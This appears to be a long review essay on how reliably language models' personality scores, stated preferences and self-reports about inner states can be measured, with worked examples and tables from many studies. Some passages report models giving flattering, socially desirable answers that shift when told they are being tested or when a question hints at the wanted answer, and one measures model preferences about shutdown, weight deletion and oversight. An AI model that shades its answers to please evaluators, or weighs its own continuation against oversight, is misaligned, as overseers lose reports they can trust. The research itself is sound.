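Four of the models said "yes" too often, while GPT-4o was nearly balanced. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often each model had originally chosen the second option. But a "no" to that question means the first option. The totals are consistent with acquiescence, but they could also result from difficulty processing the word "disagree".

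Reverse-keyed items don't detect every response habit. A respondent who always gives the flattering answer agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", as a calm person would. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and the decomposition counts it as part of the trait.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias in every model tested. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 when each prompt contained one item to 2.02 when it contained 20, while its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with a single item. Reverse-keying all the items roughly halved the shift, so acquiescence can't account for all of it.

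### The case for reliable personality scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with the same 300-item inventory. They gave each of 18 models 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. One biography describes someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. They presented each item separately and took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's response.

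Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o and from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. It was close to zero for most base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and between 0.29 and 0.53 for the small Mistral 7B Instruct. To test validity, the researchers compared the scores with those from a second, 44-item personality questionnaire. For the two best models, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at an average of 0.90. The scores also correlated with related measures largely as they do in people, with higher agreeableness linked to lower aggression, for example.

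*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The biographies are an essential part of those configurations. Serapio-García and colleagues explain that they had to vary the prompts because reliability and validity can't be calculated without variation. When Sühr and colleagues left out personas, the models' answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

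Acquiescence can't explain these alphas, because the inventory has nearly as many reverse items as forward ones. Social desirability might explain part of them. Across the two questionnaires, scores for different traits correlated at 0.42 on average for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a biography that raised one desirable trait tended to raise the others. With 100 personas, Sühr and colleagues didn't find the five separate factors found in people's answers. In an exploratory analysis by Serapio-García and colleagues, just over 72% of items fitted the expected factor for the two best models, but under 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

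The 1,250 prompts also combine 50 biographies with 25 wordings, and alpha counts every difference between prompts as a difference between respondents. If one wording makes answers more extreme, it raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, which looks like a stronger trait.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of wording and personas separately in 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols. For many items, the equivalent versions explained more of the variation than the personas did, even in the largest models. The instruction and the symbols usually mattered more than the wording of the item. This result depends on the personas chosen, because a more varied set would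 have explained more of the variation. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4o, so the study casts doubt on the high alphas but does not refute them.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies used the same inventory but calculated correlations across different kinds of respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether one model's answers differ consistently when it plays different people. Their alpha of 0.97 over 60 items implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between items. Meyer and colleagues tested whether different models, with no persona, differ consistently from one another, and found almost no correlation between items on balanced instruments. These results are compatible because a model could play distinct characters consistently even if the models in the panel don't differ consistently without personas.

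Like the persona method, a comparison between models doesn't show whether any one of them has a trait of its own. Consider three invented models that answer questions about agreeableness:

| Model | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| Second | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Third | 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 | −0.5 |

Bias accounts for about 99% of the variance between these models, yet each one agrees with the agreeable statements and rejects the disagreeable ones. The trait's share is tiny because the models are almost equally agreeable, which is a case of range restriction. The questionnaire would be useless for choosing the most agreeable of the three, but it would support the claim that all three describe themselves as agreeable.

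Researchers can assess a single model by comparing its scores on forward and reverse items. Relative to the midpoint, the forward items give a trait score of $(\hat\theta-m)+\hat b$ and the reverse items give $(\hat\theta-m)-\hat b$. Both scores fall on the same side of the midpoint only if the trait estimate differs from the midpoint by more than the size of the bias. The model that answers 4 to everything fails this test. The first model in the table passes, with scores of 4.6 and 3.6, although its exact level of agreeableness is uncertain.

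Many real models probably fail as well. In the data from Meyer and colleagues, most models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, so even small biases could reverse the conclusion. These estimates are stronger evidence against default personalities than the 81% to 90%, which would be compatible with a trait that all the models share. However, asking each item separately may have helped keep the estimates near the midpoint. In the study by Salecha and colleagues, GPT-4's scores were also fairly close to the midpoint when each prompt contained one item, and moved away from it when each contained 20. It is unclear whether the scores from longer prompts are closer to a real disposition or only more flattering.

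Models can also differ from one another consistently without differing in broad traits. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how arousing or moral they were, five times each at temperature 1. They separated the variance in ratings into agreement among models about a word, each model's overall bias, each model's word-specific differences, and noise. The word-specific differences accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association.

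A habit of rating everything high can't explain those differences, because the analysis removes each model's overall bias. Quirks of a single prompt probably don't explain them either, because a model's unusual ratings on one property were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other 13 than from other models' ratings. But these are judgments about words, and a model that reliably rates "thunder" as unusually exciting may still answer inconsistently when asked whether it worries about things.

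## Whether stated preferences hold up across askings

A single choice is weak evidence of a preference. A model that picks a car over $3,000 may value the car more, but it may also have picked the car because it was listed first or because of random sampling. Researchers therefore say that a model prefers one option to another if it picks that option more often than not across many askings. This definition applies whether or not the model wants anything.

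### Fixed values plus noise

Random utility models assume that every option has a fixed value, called its utility, and that each choice adds random noise to it. The chooser takes whichever option comes out higher. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every option, the chance of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the utilities, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

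Preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Strong stochastic transitivity extends this to probabilities. If A is chosen over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, A must be chosen over C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures. The formula gives a more exact prediction of 78%, because A's utility is $0.52s$ above B's and B's is $0.25s$ above C's.

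Strong stochastic transitivity can fail if some comparisons are noisier than others, even when every option has a fixed value. Suppose C is a vague option, such as a mystery prize, and comparisons with it are three times as noisy as the comparison of A with B. If A still beats B 70% of the time and B still beats C 60% of the time, A beats C only 67% of the time, which is below the 70% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. Fixed values would still rule out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

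### The case for coherent utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models get larger. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments, the models answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with the outcomes in both orders.

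The researchers then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average value and amount of noise. The fitted utilities predicted choices on unseen pairs more accurately for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. The largest had cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from a model that answered at random.

The utilities also implied disturbing trade-offs. Judging by its choices, GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States the same as one in Japan, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

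Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed punctuation and option labels, rephrased the questions, or added long passages of unrelated software text. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they report high correlations between versions in every case. These checks are more thorough than those in most studies of model preferences, but they were easier to pass because the outcomes varied so widely. Any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike, and such obvious comparisons raise correlations and prevent cycles. The trade-offs between lives depend on much closer comparisons.

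Transitivity also doesn't show that the utilities are values, because a model that always chose the more cheerfully worded outcome would have transitive preferences too.

### Indifference or position bias

Even the best models in the study sometimes chose "A" in both orders, so that their choice between two outcomes depended on which came first. On such pairs GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. They give two pieces of evidence:

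- GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000.
- Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Utilities fitted to these averages predicted unseen choices better than utilities fitted to one order.

Position bias alone would produce both results. Suppose a model has fixed utilities but also a constant bias towards the first option, equal to 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. The table shows how often it picks the outcome with higher utility.

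| Gap in utility | Better outcome listed first | Better outcome listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 100% | 93% | 97% |

This model usually picks the first option when the gap is small and the better outcome when the gap is large, as GPT-4o did with the car. Averaging the orders also improves the fit, because it cancels much of the bias. In the middle row, the model still has a preference, but the bias usually overrides it.

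Adding a third answer, "no preference", could distinguish indifference from position bias. If the model is indifferent, it should choose the new answer on the pairs where it previously said "A" in both orders, and keep its other choices. If it has a position bias, it should still choose the first outcome on those pairs. The position of "no preference" would have to vary, since position bias could affect that answer too.

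Another test would be to vary the amount of money in smaller steps. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000, but always preferred $5,000 to $2,000, it could not value the car the same as both amounts.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added an option to express indifference and report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. This suggests that forced choices can make a model appear to have preferences. But to tell whether the model was indifferent or had a position bias, researchers would need to compare the pairs on which it chose the new option with those on which its forced choice had depended on the order of the options.

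Newer models still show order effects. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had four models choose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Each model compared all 496 pairs of 32 qualities in both orders, under eight versions of the question and with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Position bias (0 to 1) | Winner changed when the options swapped places |
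|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

The two columns suggest that nearly all of Claude's reversals favoured the same position, while GPT's were split between the two positions and could be largely random. Either explanation could account for Claude's result. All the qualities were desirable, so a model might well be indifferent between many of them.

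Yazan judged the rankings largely stable across versions of the question because only 26 of 384 changes in a quality's score were statistically significant. But each score was based on 31 comparisons, and the smallest significant change that Yazan describes was 11 percentage points, so the test could have missed many smaller changes.

### Asking for the same preference in another format

If a model has fixed utilities, different ways of asking should reveal the same ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by giving five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions about social and political attitudes. The models answered on a four-point scale at temperature 0. The researchers reversed the order of the scale and varied whether the models answered with a number or with words.

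These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the answers to about a third of the questions by one step would produce an average shift of that size. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because averaging by country removes most of the variation between individuals. But it is fair for studies that claim to identify which country's values a model shares, since the choice of format could change which country they identify.

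In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking models about money. The models read a description of a person and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, rather than stating their own preferences. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both cost $300. If asked how much cheaper the second flight would have to be for the person to find both offers equally good, the model should answer $60.

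Six models answered 300 such questions 15 times each. The researchers let each item's value vary freely, without assuming which features mattered, and looked for values that would reproduce a model's average answers. In every model, the mismatch was too large for one set of values to explain all the answers. The table shows the average mismatch as a share of listed prices, and how often answers to the two kinds of question conflicted.

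| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, hotels | Significant disagreements, of 48 | Opposite choices, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest misfit on hotels, probably because its answers varied more between calls. Noisy answers increase the misfit and make any particular disagreement harder to establish.

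The last column shows how often a model clearly favoured different offers under the two kinds of question. These reversals were much rarer than disagreements about amounts, so the models' rankings were more consistent than their prices. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, but they note that people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how the question is framed.

### One ranking or several

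Contradictory choices might also come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random (A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B) each time it is asked. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The overall preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Voting theorists have long known that majority votes can produce the same paradox.

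Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven open models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair from sets of 50 items on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment
- which of two US cities has more people
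- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model saw four versions of the prompt and both orders. For each triple of items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60%, but A beats C only 65%, the shortfall is five points. The average shortfall was larger than a single ranking plus sampling noise would produce, even with the prompt and order held fixed, so averaging over different prompts can't fully explain it.

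They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. In most cases, this model predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did. The table shows the excess shortfall on the moral dilemmas and the effective number of rankings, which is lower when a few rankings dominate.

| Model | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas | Rankings, moral dilemmas | Rankings, city populations |
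|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 points | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 points | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 points | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 points | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings on moral and aesthetic questions as plural values, calling a model a "parliament of thoughts". The table gives some reason to doubt this, because Gemma 4 violated strong stochastic transitivity but needed only one ranking. The violations must therefore sometimes have another cause, possibly unequal noise. The test Chawla's team used assumes that all options are equally noisy, so it doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, in which noise differs between outcomes. The cycles that Chawla's team also reports are harder to reconcile with that model.

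OLMo's answers about city populations required almost five rankings, even though only one order is correct. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". DeepSeek, for example, placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Similar confusion could also produce several rankings on moral questions.

Each request contained only one comparison, so nobody observed a model using a whole ranking. The rankings were also apparently fitted to all four prompts and both orders together, so one "ranking" could be the model's response to a particular prompt, which would make it a context-dependent preference. Fitting each prompt separately would test this.

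### How much belongs to the model

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used variance components to estimate how much a measured preference depends on the method of measurement. The study tested eight models on 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and free time. It used five methods, with five repeats each. The methods were choosing between two outcomes, predicting that choice, stating an exchange rate, and two tasks that measured how much of a stated penalty a model would accept to collect points.

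The study collected 11,528 responses. The main analysis required complete data, so it covered only five models and left out Llama, Hermes and Claude. Claude had refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered zero on every scored exchange-rate item.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Outcome: differences shared by all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome: differences specific to a model and shared by all instruments | 2.7% |
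| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the model-specific signal depends on the instrument, a figure that comes from comparing the 18.6% with the 2.7%. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same figure averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% in one simulation in twenty, so the result isn't just noise.

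Hung also reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 for a model's ranking of the outcomes, and estimates that raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. But these figures concern how a model's ranking differs from the other models' rankings. The five models' rankings correlated at 0.62 to 0.95, so there was little difference to measure, which is another case of range restriction.

A claim about what one model prefers can also count the preferences that it shares with the others. With Hung's variance components, the coefficient for a model's whole ranking is

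$$\frac{0.188+0.028}{0.188+0.028+\frac{0.312+0.196}{5}+\frac{0.328}{25}}=0.65,$$

and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments. With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is only 0.21.

Even these values may be too high, because the five instruments weren't independent. Rankings from choosing and from predicting the choice correlated at 0.99, and those from the two cost tasks correlated at 0.86. Forced-choice rankings did not agree with the cost tasks, correlating at 0.01 with one and −0.29 with the other, although Hung could not fully rule out a reversed scale in the second.

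The families may also measure different things. Preferring one state of the world to another differs from accepting a sacrifice to obtain it, so some disagreement could be legitimate.

Results also varied by outcome. Models differed consistently in how they valued human oversight, with a coefficient of 0.894. The study found no consistent differences between models across instruments for weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power or the ability to leave a distressing conversation, but this doesn't mean that models are indifferent to those outcomes.

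### Anthropic's trade-off test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a test that varied wording and framing separately. In interviews, the model had suggested changes to its own treatment, termed "welfare interventions." Anthropic then had several models choose between such an intervention and an outcome in which Claude was helpful or avoided harm. The smallest helpful outcome was saving a user several hours of work.

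The models answered each question 30 times, with different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview's flip rate was 8%, so two of its answers to the same question differed at most 15% of the time. Every other model's flip rate was below 24%. By this measure, the preferences were fairly stable.

Changing the framing had a much larger effect. A neutral version contained only the question of which situation the model would prefer. Another opened with a statement that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and a third included the further statement that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often two earlier models chose the intervention over saving a user several hours.

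| Model | Neutral | Welfare team mentioned | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

For Mythos Preview, the figure for the neutral version was 59%. The card gives conflicting figures for the version that mentions the welfare team, but both are more than 20 points higher.

A model can have a low flip rate and still show shifts of this size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and always repeats its answer when asked again under the same framing, so its flip rate within each framing is zero. If it chooses the intervention on 47 questions under one framing and 80 under another, at least 33 of its answers depend on the framing.

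Some preferences depended less on the framing. Anthropic also had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a set of 3,600. Mythos Preview's rankings under five different framings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. The set included harmful requests, which the model ranked low, and these probably raised the correlations. Its ranking of the tasks by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with its preferences, but this isn't a sign of inconsistency, because it was asked a different question.

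### Noise or context

Repeating a question in one context, like rewording it, reduces noise but can't show how a preference depends on context. Averaging over contexts can also hide that dependence. For example, the average of Opus 4.6's figures for the neutral and welfare-team framings is 63.5%, which wouldn't predict its choices under either framing.

Researchers can distinguish noise from dependence on context by splitting the repeated answers within each context in half. If the variation is only noise, one half should predict another equally well whether they come from the same context or different ones. If the preference depends on context, halves from the same context will predict each other better than halves from different contexts.

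Some dependence on context is reasonable. A person may want soup in winter and salad in summer without being inconsistent, because the weather affects how good each one is. Similarly, a model could have good reason to choose differently after learning that another agent will complete any leftover tasks, but not after the answer scale is reversed. Mentioning the welfare team is harder to classify, because the model could take it as a sign that its answer may have consequences or as a hint about which answer the questioner wants.

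Models can keep the same ranking when the context changes, even if their percentages shift. In Anthropic's test, the ranking of models by how often they chose the interventions was the same under every framing, with Opus 4.6 choosing them more often than Sonnet 4.6 each time. But whether Opus 4.6 preferred the interventions to saving a user several hours depended on the framing.

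## Self-reports about inner states and safety-relevant dispositions

People usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking, but a language model's answer may only repeat what a person would say, because the model learned to write from people who describe their pain. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) considered how such answers could become evidence about whether a system has experiences, desires or other states that matter morally. They thought existing models' self-reports were no evidence of such states. They proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the skill would carry over to questions that nobody can check.

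Consistency is one test of a model's self-reports. If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", its answers are weaker evidence. The same is true if it contradicts itself when given an identical prompt again.

### The argument for consistency

The reasoning behind the test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is in some state that the question is about.
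2. That state causes the answer.
3. The model understands both wordings, and the change of wording doesn't alter the state.
4. The answer should therefore be the same under both wordings.

If the answers differ, at least one premise is false, but the test can't show which. Perez and Long give the example of a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot probably does feel pain, but its words are unrelated to what it feels, so the second premise is false. The third premise can also be false. A model may take on different personas in different contexts, and if its states differ between personas, two contradictory reports could both be true.

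Stable answers, however, don't establish that a model is introspecting, meaning that its own internal states inform its answers. Introspection would produce stable answers as long as those states didn't change, but so would memorising a script about its feelings or being trained to play a character with settled opinions. The invented figures below illustrate how much a consistency test can reveal.

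| Source of the answers | Probability before the test | Chance of stable answers | Probability if answers are stable | Probability if answers are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 10% | 90% | 15% | 2% |
| Script or trained persona | 45% | 90% | 69% | 11% |
| Improvisation from cues in the prompt | 45% | 20% | 15% | 87% |

Stable answers raise the probability of introspection from 10% to 15%, but only because they make improvisation less likely. A script remains four and a half times as likely as introspection. Unstable answers are more informative, and cut the probability of introspection to about 2%.

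Stability can count against a report. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives perfectly repeatable readings, and a model that says it is calm in every situation may be no more informative. A good report changes when, and only when, the state changes. To test for that, researchers need a way to tell whether the state has changed without relying on the report.

### A wellbeing questionnaire with irrelevant instructions

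In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025, updated 2026), Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item version of Ryff's wellbeing scale, which covers topics such as autonomy, purpose in life and relations with others. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 in a separate request, and completed the whole scale 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Total scores can range from 42 to 294.

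The researchers then added one of five things to the prompt and repeated the test:

- an instruction to return the answer in a code block
- an instruction to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol
- an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word
- a conversation between two people about their insecurities, which the model also had to rate for publication in a newspaper
- a system prompt telling the model to dislike cats

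| Model | Nothing added | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Conversation | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | – | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

The table gives average totals. Within each condition, the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 12 points, so a plain retest would have made the scores look dependable. The largest shift was 43 points, or about one point per item. For Opus 4, the variance component is about 82 for the added text and about 18 between runs, so the added text accounts for roughly 82% of the variation in its totals. Sonnet 3.7 has no score for flowers because it refused to answer too many items.

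The prompts that Tagliabue and Dung describe as semantically equivalent aren't paraphrases of each other. The statements stayed the same, but the added text gave the model another task, a new topic or a new dislike. A conversation about insecurity might reasonably affect how anyone answers questions about wellbeing. The code block is the cleanest test because it only changes the format. It raised Opus 4's total by 26 points and Sonnet 4's by 20, and had no clear effect on the other two models.

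The researchers conclude that the scale doesn't measure one stable state of welfare, although the answers remained coherent within each condition. They compare the shifts to turning a radio dial and landing on a different station.

However, their test of coherence was easy to pass. It required the answers to have a standard deviation below 2 on at least four of the scale's six parts. A model that chose "a little agree" for all 42 statements would pass, even though half of them are reverse-keyed and its answers would contradict each other. Any model that gave the same answer to every item would score 168 in total. With nothing added to the prompt, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes all scored within 10 points of that. They may have mostly given noncommittal answers, as Tagliabue and Dung expected of models trained to express uncertainty. If so, the additions to the prompt may have made the models'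 answers less noncommittal without switching the models from one coherent self-description to another. Sonnet 3.7, with averages of 210 to 253 in most conditions, doesn't fit this explanation.

Results also depend on which models are tested. Most of the commercial models the researchers tried refused such questions up to 80–100% of the time, and the researchers attribute this to training. A model that always refuses is highly consistent, but if its developers rewarded it for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none.

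### Relief on an impossible task

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) changed what models read about their state while keeping their situation the same. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data for validation, and the software rejected every submission with a new demand. With each action, the models had to describe their current state in a few words and rate its aversiveness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Each model did ten runs per condition at temperature 0.

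The models could also call a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool actually did nothing except return a message saying that the reset was complete. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points between the call to this tool and the next action, although no run succeeded at the task.

Ratings might fall after any break from rejected submissions, so in other runs Szeider instead offered a tool that checked the system's status. Szeider also tested the relief-themed description and message separately.

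| Model | Relief tool | Status tool | Relief in description only | Relief in message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

The relief tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than the status tool did, which is a better estimate of the framing's effect than 1.17. The description alone produced the full effect.

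In another condition, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on their progress and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" in the tool's text as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still gave ratings more than a point lower after using the tool. Opus stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison.

One weakness is that the models chose when to call the tool. According to its description, they should use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", so a model that called it had a reason to report strain at that moment, which would inflate the rating before the supposed relief. This seems to explain part of the drop for Opus, whose average rating was 4.00 when it called the tool, 2.55 at the next action, and 3.01 over all its actions in those runs. But Opus averaged 3.65 in the runs with the status tool, so the relief framing also seems to have lowered its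 ratings overall. Triggering the tool at random moments would separate the two effects.

Szeider points out that the ratings may still be faithful. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain, because expecting relief reduced the pain. Similarly, the description of the tool may have changed the model's internal processing, and the model may have reported that change correctly. In that case, the third premise of the argument above is false, because the words altered the state. If the model instead only wrote what suited a story about relief, the second premise is false.

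In either case, the ratings are useless for judging how the task is going. The difference matters for assessing the model's welfare, but Szeider's experiment can't show which case applies because it recorded only what the models wrote.

### Whether asking changes the answer

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared numeric ratings with probe measurements of a model's internal activations. A probe is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a concept. To find the direction for wellbeing, they told a model to respond as if happy and as if sad, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

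Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", or asked an equivalent question about another state. They left each question and answer out of the conversation history so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Averaged over models, an increase of one standard deviation in the probe's score during the preceding reply was associated with an increase of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. When the researchers read the probe at the start of the answer to the question, the association was 0.09 to 0.33. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive association, the probe's score explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings when read before the question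 and 13.6% when read after it.

A retest wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers calculated each rating as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so an identical prompt would return practically the same rating every time, and any effect of the question itself would be part of that rating.

The rating question typically shifted the probe readings by 3.1 standard deviations from their values at the start of the model's reply to the user's next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as far, so the mention of feelings wasn't the cause. Both questions asked for a bare number, whereas the researchers had trained the probes on ordinary prose, so some of the shift may reflect the change in answer format rather than a change in anything like wellbeing. Martorell and Bianchi also note that a probe read as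 the model answers the rating question may partly pick up the rating itself, because the model computes both in the same step.

When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings carried some information. But they weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only nine of the 32 combinations, close to the eight expected from choosing among four probes at random. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". As a conversation went on, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

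Larger models' ratings didn't track the earlier state any better, although the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. The probes may also measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state behind it. Even if they do, a rating that hardly reflects the tone of the model's last reply is a poor guide to how the model was doing at the time.

### Welfare interviews at Anthropic

Anthropic relies heavily on self-reports in the welfare sections of its system cards. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, about 17 aspects of its circumstances, such as its lack of long-term memory. Opus 4.6 conducted about 50 interviews on each topic, varying its persona, style and follow-up questions. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview summed up its view, suggested an improvement, and rated its sentiment and its uncertainty on seven-point scales.

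An LLM judge scored consistency by reading the summaries from different interviews on the same topic. Mythos Preview averaged above 8, where 8 means "highly consistent". To measure susceptibility to leading questions, Anthropic had some interviewers push for positive answers and others for negative ones, then compared the resulting average sentiment. Mythos Preview was still somewhat susceptible, but newer models were generally more consistent and harder to lead than older ones.

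The consistency score is difficult to interpret because the summaries shared so many caveats. Mythos Preview said in every interview that it was highly uncertain about its own moral status, and the summaries consisted mostly of such caveats. Two summaries could share nearly all of them and still differ in substance on the interview topic.

The sentiment ratings avoid that problem, but nearly all of them fall in a narrow range, which limits how much they can disagree. About 43% were mildly negative, 21% neutral and 34% mildly positive. Two ratings picked at random from the whole set would match about 34% of the time and would rarely differ by more than two points. An intraclass correlation could show whether the ratings varied more between topics than between interviews on the same topic.

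Answers to less structured questions can vary more. In three longer interviews, Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview internal documents about its development and a draft of the system card. The model estimated the probability that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at between 5% and 40%. Framing also changed the model's choices in the trade-off test described earlier.

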